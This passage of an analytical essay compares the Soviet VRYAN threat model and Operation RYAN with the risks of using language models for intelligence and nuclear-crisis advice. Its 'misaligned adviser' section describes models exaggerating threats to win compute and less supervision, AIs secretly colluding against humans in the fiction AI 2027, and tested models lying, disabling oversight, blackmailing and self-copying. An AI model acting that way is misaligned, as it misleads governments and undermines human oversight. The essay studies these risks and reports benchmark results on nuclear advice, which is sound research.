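The board suspected that Soviet leaders' training might have inclined them to believe a computer. Almost all of the top leaders had trained as engineers, and the model offered a seemingly scientific way to settle a confusing question. Soviet ideology may also have helped. According to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study published by the CIA, Marxist theorists in the 1970s were convinced that the correlation of forces had a scientific basis and was moving permanently in their favour. A leader brought up on that theory would not have found it strange to express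 the correlation of forces as a number. Although these factors could have made the score persuasive, there is no record of a Politburo member saying that it persuaded him.

### The search for signs of attack

Fischer reports that in early 1981 the KGB used a computer program developed several years earlier, presumably VRYAN, to forecast world trends. The result was, in effect, that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. That May the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a closed conference of his officers that Ronald Reagan's new administration was preparing for nuclear war. He ordered a worldwide effort, Operation RYAN, to detect the preparations. The forecast may have contributed to the order, but Fischer considers the origins of RYAN unclear and gives more attention to American military probes near Soviet borders, which had begun that February.

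RYAN depended on people watching buildings and reading newspapers. In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London station a standing assignment to look for signs of a coming attack, including changes in blood bank stocks. Headquarters believed that seven to ten days would pass between a preliminary Western decision to attack and the attack itself, and that the preparations would be visible. Stations had to report every two weeks even if they found nothing. Elsewhere the KGB asked for information on the movement of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings.

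None of the KGB officers in London assigned to the task believed that an attack was imminent, but they sent what headquarters wanted. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for the British, later called this a "vicious circle". One officer reported a local campaign for blood donors, and in March 1984 headquarters praised the item as especially interesting. That month the station also sent a top-priority cable about a cruise missile exercise, marked "of strategic importance". The story had come from a British newspaper. KGB reports usually left out specific sources, so readers in Moscow could not tell whether an item came from a newspaper or a spy. The board says that even such innocuous items entered the database, though outsiders do not know whether they affected the score.

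East German files, published in translation with commentaries in *Forecasting Nuclear War* by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describe the system in more detail. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, helped the KGB compile a catalogue that had grown to 292 indicators by 1986. Some were sensible, such as the movements of the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war. Others seem to have been copied from the Warsaw Pact's own plans, on the assumption that the West would prepare for war as the East would, for example by slaughtering cattle in large numbers. The KGB and the Stasi also had good spies inside NATO headquarters and knew that the alliance's crisis procedures were meant to give warning of a Soviet attack, but they decided that NATO could also use those procedures to launch an attack of its own.

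The two services do not appear to have ranked or weighted the indicators, so an officer who found 30 of the 292 positive had no rule for deciding whether that was a lot. VRYAN had the opposite problem, with a precise scale but no evidence for where to set the thresholds. Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of Soviet foreign intelligence, told the East Germans in August 1984 that there was a "problem of not getting deceived" by the indicators.

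The files also refer to problems with software and algorithms that the two services apparently never resolved, and Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, remarked that Soviet plans for computers often were not carried out. These comments concern the processing of RYAN reports and may not apply to the scoring model. Gordievsky had described a large model of the correlation of forces, but he placed it at the Ministry of Defence, not the KGB. There may have been two models, or one that informants described differently.

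### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year they also tried a new message format and rehearsed, on paper, moving forces from normal readiness through each stage of alert. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the first American Pershing II missiles were due in West Germany within weeks. Soviet planners expected only minutes of warning if those missiles were fired, and their war plans assumed that NATO would attack under cover of an exercise.

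On 8 or 9 November KGB headquarters told its stations in Western Europe to report on a supposed alert at American bases. The Soviet military response was larger than for any earlier Able Archer exercise. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Ordinary flights stopped from 4 to 10 November, which probably kept more aircraft ready for combat, while Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions. The Soviet alert was over by 11 November.

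American intelligence did not learn the full extent of the Soviet alert until two weeks after the exercise. During the exercise, Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Forces in Europe, noticed the increased Soviet readiness and advised against raising American readiness in return. The board called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". If he had advised raising it, Soviet officers watching for an attack under cover of an exercise would have seen American forces actually going on alert during one.

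These events have a known connection with Operation RYAN's standing instructions, but not with VRYAN's score. For months, the instructions had included warnings to officers that an attack might be coming and that changes at Western bases would be a sign of it.

### The American estimates of 1984

In May 1984, six months after Able Archer, American intelligence agencies first assessed in a formal estimate whether the Soviet fear might be real. They wrote that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". In their view, Soviet talk of war was propaganda aimed at turning Western opinion against the new missiles. They repeated the judgement almost word for word in an August estimate.

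The propaganda theory was reasonable, because the Soviet Union was campaigning against the missiles, but the board objected to the analysts' certainty. They admitted in the May estimate that they had inadequate information on the "current mind-set of the Soviet political leadership", which was what they were judging. They relied on the absence of a general alert of Soviet forces, without explaining that the United States had not seen one since the Second World War. After Able Archer, analysts had also assumed that Soviet units they had no information about had stayed at normal readiness.

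They also lacked evidence about their own side. Since 1981 the US Navy and Air Force had been sending ships and aircraft close to the Soviet Union, partly to keep Soviet commanders guessing. In one exercise 83 American and allied ships slipped past Soviet surveillance into northern waters, and in another, in the spring of 1983, navy aircraft simulated a bombing run over a Soviet-held island. Only a small circle in the White House and the Pentagon knew the full programme. According to Fischer, the May estimate noted that nobody had compared American and Soviet movements in detail. Analysts who did not know what Soviet radar operators had seen would naturally find the Soviet leaders' alarm harder to explain.

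William Casey, the CIA's director, sent Reagan a different view in June 1984. His warning staff had listed measures that were expensive for the Soviet Union, such as keeping army trucks back from the harvest, and Casey argued that such measures were better evidence of real concern than speeches. Reagan called the list "really scary". Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that Soviet leaders could fear an American attack, because he knew the idea was preposterous. Jervis had described this error in his spiral model.

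In another estimate in 1988, the agencies accepted that RYAN reflected high-level political concern and said the computer's results might have contributed to the KGB's sense of urgency. They put this discussion in a restricted annex that few policymakers could read. The board urged analysts in such cases to set out several explanations and the risk of wrongly rejecting each one.

### How serious the scare was

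Historians disagree about whether the fear of 1983 was as great as the board believed. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) argues that RYAN was far from operational during Able Archer and that the Warsaw Pact watched the exercise calmly. He traces the story of a near-war mostly to four published versions of Gordievsky's recollections. In their memoirs, Soviet officials discuss the Korean airliner at length but don't mention Able Archer. Historians who have used Eastern European archives tend to be more sceptical of the war scare than those who rely on Western ones.

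Andropov's private remarks support the sceptics. In July 1981, two months after he launched RYAN, he told the head of the Stasi that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He thought they wanted superiority so that they could declare "checkmate" without fighting, but added that he might be wrong. This view was almost the opposite of VRYAN's premise. At a Politburo meeting in May 1983, the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, doubted that the United States would dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason.

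Fischer's commentary on the Stasi files is milder than his CIA study. He counts himself among those whom Gordievsky's cables had "mesmerized", and concludes that the Soviet leaders were nervous but not terrified. The board had reported, apparently based on how things looked from London, that interest in RYAN was fading by the middle of 1984, but the files show that the KGB set up a new 300-post division for it that July. The monthly reports continued until April 1989, when the superpowers were already scrapping missiles.

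Some of the disagreement is over whether RYAN was "operational". In 1983 the London station was plainly receiving instructions and sending reports, but the central office that was supposed to combine such reports did not yet exist in its later form. American intelligence detected higher readiness in some Soviet air divisions, so the board's evidence for the air alert does not depend on Gordievsky. But that alert is better evidence of what air force commanders were told to do than of what the Politburo believed. The most defensible reading is that Soviet leaders really feared American superiority and took precautions against a surprise attack, but did not conclude that one was about to happen. If so, the American estimates of 1984 were closer to the truth than the board allowed, though still much too confident.

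The board could not tell how far VRYAN influenced the Politburo, but the timing suggests that its influence was limited. By 1984 the score had fallen to within five points of the critical threshold, so leaders who trusted it should have been most alarmed that year and the next. Instead, Soviet leaders agreed in November 1984 to return to arms talks, and by early 1985 the fear of a surprise attack was fading, even though the Soviet economy had not become any stronger.

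### The comparison with language models

A language model advising on a rival would share VRYAN's weakness of relying on the premises it is given. Its users supply many of them, often without noticing. An official who asks how close a rival is to the point where it would attack has assumed that such a point exists, and a model may answer with a date or a percentage. The model would also depend on the people who give it information. If it received the London station's cables without their sources, it would have little reason to doubt that a newspaper story was secret intelligence.

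VRYAN could only return a score. A language model given the sources, however, could point out that British hospitals are always asking for blood, so their appeals are weak evidence of preparations for war. It could also challenge the question, list other explanations for the same evidence, or point out that the Americans did not attack in 1961, when they had a much better chance. These abilities would have been useful in Moscow if someone there had been willing to consider the answers.

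VRYAN was easier to inspect than a language model. Each of its 40,000 weights belonged to an element that people had chosen, so a sceptical analyst with access could have changed the weight on, say, currency reserves and run the program again. A language model has billions of weights, set by training on text, and no single one represents a country's currency reserves. VRYAN's scores were also comparable from month to month, as long as the KGB left the weights alone. A fall from 50 to 45 meant something in the data had changed, even if both numbers were arbitrary. When a supplier replaces a language model with a newer one, the assessment of a rival can change even if the rival has done nothing.

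## How an AI assessment can be distorted before an official reads it

The KGB chose VRYAN's premises itself, whereas a language model's premises come from people who mostly never meet: those who wrote its training text, the developers who trained it to answer, the intelligence services that collected the evidence, and the analyst who asked the question. Any of them can skew an assessment of a rival, usually without meaning to. There is much better evidence for these unintended distortions than for deliberate ones.

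### Whose view of the world a model learns

Language models learn mainly from public text, and some countries publish far more of it than others. A model trained on many American articles about a disputed strait and few from the other side will tend to describe the dispute in American terms. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) examined how popular models treat different countries' accounts of historical events and found that the models favoured some countries over others. Simple attempts to remove this preference had little effect.

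In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) traced most of the slant to *post-training* rather than to the text the models learned from. Post-training is the stage in which a model that can already predict text learns to follow instructions and give answers that people like. They compared seven small models before and after this stage. Each model read about an incident between two countries, such as one country shooting down a military aircraft that it says came deliberately and the other says strayed by mistake. The model then had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names so that a habit of picking the first answer would not look like a preference.

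Six of the seven models shifted in the direction associated with their developer's country. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. Alibaba's Chinese model, Qwen 2.5, was roughly neutral about China before post-training, but afterwards the odds that it would side with China were about 18 to 1. The French model Mistral favoured France only when the researchers wrote to it in French, though its English answers were hard to score. If the language effect is real, an agency could get a different judgement by giving a model a translation of an intercepted message instead of the original.

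Seven models is a small sample. If each had been equally likely to move either way, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China, all seven models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the raw models may have had preferences that the test failed to detect. Still, the question Bladon and Bent asked is close to one that threat analysts face. Deciding whether a pilot strayed or was sent means judging intention, and a model biased against one country may interpret the same flight as an accident or a provocation depending on whose plane it is. Other researchers have found that models' advice in simulated crises varies with the country they are advising.

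### Gaps that a model fills

A government can give a model secret reports that are missing from public text. The Pentagon has reportedly let a developer use its data in post-training, according to Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. But a secret archive contains only what the agency managed to collect, which is usually more about missile launchers than about recent private conversations between a rival's leaders. A model asked about those leaders will still answer, drawing on speeches, old cases and foreign commentary, and its guesses may read the same as claims supported by evidence.

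Missing reports can also be mistaken for reassuring ones. Suppose a missile brigade may have left its garrison on one of the past five nights, and the other side has a photograph from only one of those nights, showing the brigade still there. An analyst who had put the chance of a departure at 50 per cent should lower it only to 44 per cent, because a photograph from a single night would miss a departure four times out of five. "Imagery shows no departure" is an accurate summary, but it sounds far more reassuring than a 44 per cent chance that the brigade left. American analysts made a similar mistake after Able Archer, when they assumed that Soviet units they knew nothing about had stayed at normal readiness.

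Unlike a good human analyst, an AI model often doesn't say how thin its evidence is, according to research reviewed in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026). One team found that models tend to sound helpful and decisive rather than express uncertainty. In a 2023 study, models' stated confidence averaged 94 per cent, regardless of the quality of their explanations. Another team found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A possible surprise attack is a very severe scenario, and an official asking about one may well sound anxious. None of this research tested an intelligence agency's system, and newer models may state their confidence more accurately than those of 2023.

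### A suspicion returned as a finding

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they appear to believe or want to hear. It comes partly from post-training, where developers reward answers that people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement highly. If an official suspects that a rival is planning an attack, the model may therefore produce an assessment that supports the suspicion and cites sources for it. The KGB's London officers similarly supported their headquarters' suspicions by reporting signs of an attack that they did not believe in.

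The wording of a request strongly affects how sycophantic a model's reply is. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics and turned each into statements of the same claim, for 440 versions in all. They gave these to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two language models graded the replies for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. Questions drew almost no sycophancy, while statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Among statements, sycophancy rose with the user's expressed certainty, from a plain statement to "I believe" to "I am convinced". Telling a model not to be sycophantic helped less than having it turn the statement into a question before answering.

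This evidence suggests that an official should ask an AI whether a rival is preparing to attack rather than tell it that the rival is. But the study covered hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, not foreign governments. GPT-4o was also much more sycophantic than the two newer models, so the problem may be shrinking.

Some military writers already treat sycophancy as a serious problem. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that in June 2026 the Chinese army's newspaper called it a "severe threat" that could distort assessments and confirm choices commanders had already made. The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025) says the Dutch army is developing its own chatbot, DefGPT, to help its personnel in wartime. The article announced there, Kwik's *Digital Yes-Men* (2025), argues that better design can never remove sycophancy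 completely and that armed forces also need to train the people who use such systems. None of these arguments rests on a known military failure.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a large experiment on ordinary decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people tasks from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and judging public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's side than against it. Yet chatbot users who began on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had not used it. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent had predicted the opposite. Even when the experimenters told the chatbot to be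 more sycophantic, it did not drive people further apart than having no chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned facts from the conversation and discounted the flattery they had come to expect. Frequent AI users converged more than infrequent ones, which fits this explanation. The effect was about as large for matters of preference as for problems with a right answer, so it might well extend to questions about a rival.

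In an intelligence agency, unlike in the experiment, the person who reads an assessment is often not the person who asked for it. An analyst who typed "I am convinced that they will attack" can allow for the model's tendency to agree with its user. A minister who sees only the finished report doesn't know how the analyst put the question, and so can't make the same allowance. Sycophancy may therefore do less harm to officials who use a model themselves than to those who get its work second-hand.

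### Doubts lost in summaries

An intelligence report may go through several summaries before it reaches a minister. Each summary has to leave something out, and qualifications are tempting to cut because a sentence still reads well without them.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries dropped a quantity, so that "75 per cent of patients" became "patients", presented one study's results as generally true, or turned a description into a recommendation. For a set of medical articles, the odds of an overly broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts.

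ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained broad conclusions more often when researchers told it to avoid inaccuracies. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. So did 65 of the summaries ChatGPT-4o wrote when simply asked for a summary, and 80 of those it wrote when told to avoid inaccuracies.

The same changes would do a lot of damage in a threat assessment. Suppose a report states that two of the five missile brigades photographed in March had fuel trucks in their garrisons. One summary might turn this into a claim that the brigades keep fuel trucks in their garrisons, and a second might turn that claim into advice that the government should raise its own readiness. Leaving out probabilities also makes conclusions look more certain than they are. If a summary presents three independent judgements as facts when each is only 70 per cent likely, a conclusion that requires all three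 will look certain when it is only about 34 per cent likely. A summary can also understate a threat, since "probably not preparing to attack" easily becomes "not preparing to attack".

How much of this would happen in an agency depends heavily on the model. Claude models rarely broadened a conclusion, while LLaMA 3.3 did so in about seven cases out of ten. Making the models' output less random cut the odds of broadening by 76 per cent. The newest models in the study date from early 2025. Intelligence reports also express doubt in a more standard way than scientific papers do. American analysts, for example, use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, so a program could check whether the model had kept the word. That check would not catch the loss of a doubt expressed in a footnote, where American agencies put their disagreements about Soviet missiles.

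### Material that a foreign state plants

A state that wants to mislead a rival's analysts can now also try to mislead the software they use. It can publish false material for developers to collect as training text, or for an advisory system to find when it searches. It might want to look weaker than it is, or stronger, as Khrushchev did. A third country might use the same methods to set two others against each other.

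In an opinion piece for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Amyn Jan, a former chief AI architect at the Pentagon, and the writer Mitzi Perdue imagine an AI system confirming to officials that a rival has broken a ceasefire. The sensor data, video and several verification systems all agree, but they are all false. Jan and Perdue also report that one Russian network published more than six million coordinated articles in a year, which could mislead AI systems that treat repetition as a sign of truth.

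An AI system can overstate a threat by counting a copied report as new evidence. Suppose analysts put the odds that a rival is planning an attack at 1 to 50. Then a report appears that is ten times as likely to exist if the attack is planned as if it is not. The odds rise to 1 to 5, a probability of 17 per cent. A second, equally strong report from an independent source would raise the probability to 67 per cent. If the second report only copies the first, the probability should stay at 17 per cent, but a system that fails to notice the copying will still raise it to 67. In the earlier example of the strait, where firmness became the better policy above 20 per cent, that error would change the government's decision.

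Tools that read public material, such as the CIA's Osiris, are the most exposed to planted material, while a system that works from an agency's own satellite images is much harder to influence this way. The figure of six million articles measures effort rather than effect. Jan and Perdue's ceasefire is hypothetical, and they give no example of planted material that changed a government assessment. Human analysts also fall for copied reports. A model might do better if it is set up to check for shared wording, since it can compare thousands of articles in seconds.

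### Suppliers and agencies with an interest

A supplier can use post-training to change how a model describes a country, and a customer cannot easily undo the change. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, the odds that it would side with China fell from about 22:1 to about 4:1, still a strong preference. They could not tell whether Alibaba had intended the preference or had produced it by accident while training the model for something else.

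According to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, China's ruling party treats Chinese AI systems as instruments of political control, and at least seven Chinese developers have formidable models that anyone can download or rent cheaply. An American agency is unlikely to ask a Chinese model about China, but a government with less money might well build its AI adviser on one. If it bought an American model instead, the advice could be slanted in a different way.

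American AI suppliers have a commercial interest in how Washington sees the Chinese threat. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology executives, investors and foundations appear to have shaped the Biden administration's belief that America was racing China to build advanced AI. It also covers an advertisement about an "AI war" from the head of Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon. Thomas Lanphier, the missile-company executive who believed in 1958 that the CIA was missing Soviet tests, was in a similar position. He may have been sincere, and so may the AI executives. Their lobbying is now part of the public text from which models learn, but it is not evidence that anyone has tuned a model to exaggerate the Chinese threat. A supplier caught doing that would risk losing its contracts.

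The agency that uses the system may have an interest of its own. In Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders discuss a tool the Trump administration planned to use to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. They argue that AI in that setting cannot be an objective analyst and becomes "an agent of human proponents with a partisan agenda". Their subject is domestic regulation, but Team B's human analysts received instructions with the same flaw in 1976.

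An agency can distort an AI assessment without altering the model. It can choose what the system reads, and it can also try several models and keep the one whose estimates senior staff find realistic. The agency will then have selected a model for agreeing with its senior staff, even though everyone involved may have acted in good faith.

Reports can also be slanted before any model reads them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025) describes political filtering of the military intelligence that reaches China's leaders as a structural weakness of the country's system of government. A model that summarised filtered reports would repeat the slant in neutral-sounding prose, and leaders might well become complacent as a result. Russia's intelligence services, for example, badly underestimated Ukrainian resistance before the 2022 invasion, partly because their culture discouraged unwelcome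 news.

### The misaligned adviser

*Misalignment* is a model's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. Some researchers worry that a misaligned adviser would exaggerate foreign threats for its own benefit. They reason that almost any long-term aim is easier to achieve with more computing power and less supervision. Governments grant both more readily when they fear that caution will let a rival win. A system that assesses the rival can increase that fear with little risk of exposure, because nobody can quickly check claims about the rival's intentions. A capable enough system could work this out even if its own aims had nothing to do with the rival.

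In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, an American system called Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, including the means for a nuclear first strike, and promises that within months it can produce weapons to resist them. The generals set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop and deploy Agent-5 faster. In Beijing, Chinese systems make the same case. The American and Chinese systems have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans, and in 2029 they arrange a peace treaty that puts a jointly designed successor in charge, which kills almost everyone the following year.

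*AI 2027* is an ambiguous example of a false estimate. The scenario never states that Agent-5's claims about Chinese weapons are untrue, and by 2029 both countries are full of new weapons. Humans' own fear of China had also weakened oversight before Agent-5 existed. A committee had voted 6–4 to keep using Agent-5's predecessor, despite signs that the model was sabotaging safety research, largely because a Chinese company was only two months behind.

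Some of the risks of using AI in government do not depend on the AI scheming. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* warns that hasty adoption of AI could accelerate arms races and undermine a government's ability to act independently. It also warns that a government that adopts AI too slowly may end up rushing to adopt it in a crisis.

Exaggerating a threat might not serve a misaligned system. A government frightened of a rival's AI might become more suspicious of its own and control it more tightly, and a war could destroy the data centres the system runs on. Calming officials might therefore be the better strategy. The systems in *AI 2027* prefer a treaty to a war once they have the factories they want. The argument gives a reason to expect self-serving advice, but not necessarily alarmist advice.

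The deception could also be hard to keep up. An agency might put the same question to models from several suppliers, and the models' hidden aims, if they had any, would probably differ. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, researchers cut off communication between copies of the misaligned system and question them separately, and the copies contradict one another. But copies of a model share the same training, so they could all be biased in the same way without coordinating. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, which might give them a shared bias.

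Pistillo and colleagues review tests in which real models lied about their own actions, tried to disable their oversight and secretly tried to use prohibited tools. But deceiving a user about a task is very different from a sustained effort to mislead a government about a foreign power.

Pistillo and colleagues argue that governments should treat AI models as possible insider threats, like employees with security clearances. Most of them work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Models now run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. In research settings, models have blackmailed people, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models may not behave this way in ordinary use, since the tests were designed to provoke such behaviour.

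Their list of behaviours does not include exaggerating a foreign threat. Most of the harms that concern them, such as leaks, theft and sabotage, can leave traces for security staff to find, but a slanted estimate might not. An official reading an inflated estimate would not be able to tell whether the cause was a misaligned model, sycophancy or skewed training, and investigators could easily record a real case of misalignment as an ordinary mistake.

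## What tests show about models' advice in crises

Governments do not publish the advice they get from AI systems, so researchers describe invented crises to commercial models and record what the models recommend. The researchers usually study *escalation*, a move to a more forceful level of threat or violence.

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries during a 14-day crisis. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, including peace talks and nuclear attack. All the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and they tended to build up arms against one another. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained with human feedback. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame about the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Shrivastava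 and colleagues found that rewording a crisis, or just running it again, changed what a model decided. Developers have since replaced the models tested, but later tests built on these studies.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), who work at CSIS and the Pentagon supplier Scale AI, ran the broadest test of nuclear advice so far in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Their benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, is based on 151 short scenarios written by two scholars of international relations. Escalation is the subject of 76 scenarios, and 25 each are about arms control, stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, and deciding whether to build them. Varying the countries and adding sentences produced 9,514 prompts. The researchers gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, for about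 380,000 answers. They told each model that it was "an advisor on nuclear decision-making".

In one scenario, China has destroyed half of America's nuclear weapons with conventional strikes. The model can recommend avoiding any escalation, threatening more conventional strikes, launching a conventional offensive, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or launching a nuclear first strike. Gemini recommended the nuclear threat, on the grounds that it would set a clear red line without starting a nuclear war.

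The *nuclear-option rate*, the share of answers that choose a nuclear threat or nuclear use, ranged from 8 to 23 per cent. A model picking at random would have scored 40 per cent, since two of the five options are nuclear. All figures in the table are percentages, and every column except the last covers the escalation scenarios.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear-option rate | Nuclear use alone | Prompts where all five runs agreed | Declined arms control |
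|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55 | 8 | 0.7 | 49 | 41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40 | 10 | 0.7 | 36 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 10 | 0 | 47 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58 | 13 | 1.9 | 72 | 69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36 | 15 | under 0.01 | 47 | 44 |
| Qwen3 | 45 | 16 | 0.9 | 37 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 | 20 | 0.8 | 25 | 53 |
| GLM-4.7 | 32 | 23 | 1.0 | 31 | 72 |

Almost all of the nuclear answers were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never did. Jensen and colleagues think this fits the long-standing taboo against using them, but they worry that software which suggests nuclear threats so readily could help make them seem normal. The models are also hard to rank from calm to aggressive, because Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

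The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and on 11 per cent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and no escalation in others. DeepSeek was the least consistent, and 78 per cent of its nuclear answers came from prompts that also drew non-nuclear answers from it. An official whom it advised to make a nuclear threat could therefore often have got different advice by asking again.

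Some of this inconsistency comes from the set-up. The researchers shuffled the options before every run and set the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, to 1. At a lower temperature the runs would probably agree more often. But the official would then see the same answer every time and would not learn that the model had nearly given a different one.

### The state that the model advises

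The researchers varied the *acting state*, the country whose decision the model is advising on, in otherwise identical scenarios. The average nuclear-option rate was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 for Pakistan, 17 for Russia and France, 14 for the United Kingdom, 12 for China, 11 for India and Israel, and 10 for the United States. GLM's rate rose from 13 per cent for the United States to 55 per cent for North Korea. Every model except Claude recommended nuclear options most often to North Korea.

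These differences may reflect good strategy. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, whereas the United States can usually make a serious threat without mentioning nuclear weapons. In a smaller follow-up check, a quarter of the answers advising China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences bias, because that would require knowing what neutral advice looks like.

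The pattern would matter more if a government used a model to imagine its rival's decisions, as the CIA does with its virtual leaders. An analyst in Washington who asked GLM what North Korea should do in these crises would get a nuclear threat, or worse, more than half the time. Nobody has checked these answers against North Korea's behaviour. If the model has learned a caricature of the country from foreign commentary, an analyst who treats its answers as a forecast will get one that is too alarming.

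An earlier benchmark from the same two organisations seemed to find nearly the opposite, with the United States near the top for escalatory advice in 2025 but at the bottom in 2026. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. When the only choice was whether to use force, three of the models recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time, and no model did so for China, India or Russia. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* adds France to the countries that received more escalatory advice.

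The most likely explanation is that the two benchmarks counted different things. In the 2025 benchmark, "force" meant conventional force, such as attacks and blockades. The nuclear-option rate excludes conventional force, so advice to the United States to bomb an airfield would not count toward it. A model could advise a country with strong conventional forces to use them and a weaker country to rely on nuclear threats without contradicting itself.

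The countries and models also differed. The 2025 paper's detailed comparison covered the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and India, but not North Korea and Pakistan, which had the highest rates in 2026. Its models dated from 2024 and varied widely in how often they chose force. According to CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so about 17 per cent of the time in the two-option scenarios, and a small Llama model about 45 per cent. Differences between the scenarios probably matter less. Some of the 2025 scenarios suited only certain countries, but the results hardly changed when the researchers reran the analysis on scenarios that all five countries shared.

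CSIS attributed the 2025 pattern to the models' training data, but the technical paper offers that explanation only as a possibility. The researchers have released the 2026 answers, so anyone could now check how often the newer models recommended conventional force to each state. Until somebody does, it would be a mistake to conclude that models' advice pushes America either towards war or away from it.

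### The wording and language of the question

For each escalation scenario, Jensen and colleagues compared a plain version with versions that added two sentences. One typically said that analysts saw the rival's actions as a threat to the nation's survival, and the other raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. When the possible strike was strategic, meaning a large attack, DeepSeek's nuclear-option rate rose from 16 to 24 per cent, and the rates for GPT-5.2 and GLM rose by about 4 percentage points each. The other five models' rates did not change significantly. When the possible strike was a smaller, tactical one, only DeepSeek's rate changed significantly.

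These increases may be reasonable. If analysts say that the nation's survival is at stake, a sensible adviser may recommend stronger action. But some officials' support for a nuclear strike is not evidence about the rival, and a model that changed its recommendation because of it would be behaving more like a sycophant. The researchers always added the two sentences together, so we can't tell which one affected the models' recommendations. Their combined effect was smaller than the gap of more than 20 points between North Korea and the United States.

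A model's advice can depend heavily on the language used. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, ran nuclear scenarios in several languages. When the two sides were evenly matched or the model's side was dominant, three Claude models launched in 52 of 180 runs in English but 5 of 180 in Japanese. When its side was dominant, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched 53 per cent of the time in English, 13 per cent in Japanese, and every time in French and Portuguese. The Japanese results may reflect greater hostility to the use of nuclear weapons in Japanese writing, but that would not explain the French and Portuguese results. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

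### Advice on arms control

The arms-control scenarios are closer to the decisions that drive an arms race. Jensen and colleagues asked whether a state should cooperate with agreements that limit nuclear weapons or their spread, and the models declined between 41 and 72 per cent of the time. Restraint in a crisis did not predict cooperation. Gemini, which avoided escalation more often than any other model, declined 69 per cent of the time. Claude was among the least forceful models in crises but declined more often than five of the other seven. An agency that chose a model for its restraint in crises might therefore get one that advises against arms control.

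The advice again depended on the country. The models declined on behalf of North Korea and Israel more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the United States and the United Kingdom.

These figures probably overstate the models' reluctance, because the only options were to cooperate or not. The researchers reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. Real negotiators spend much of their time on conditions, such as inspections.

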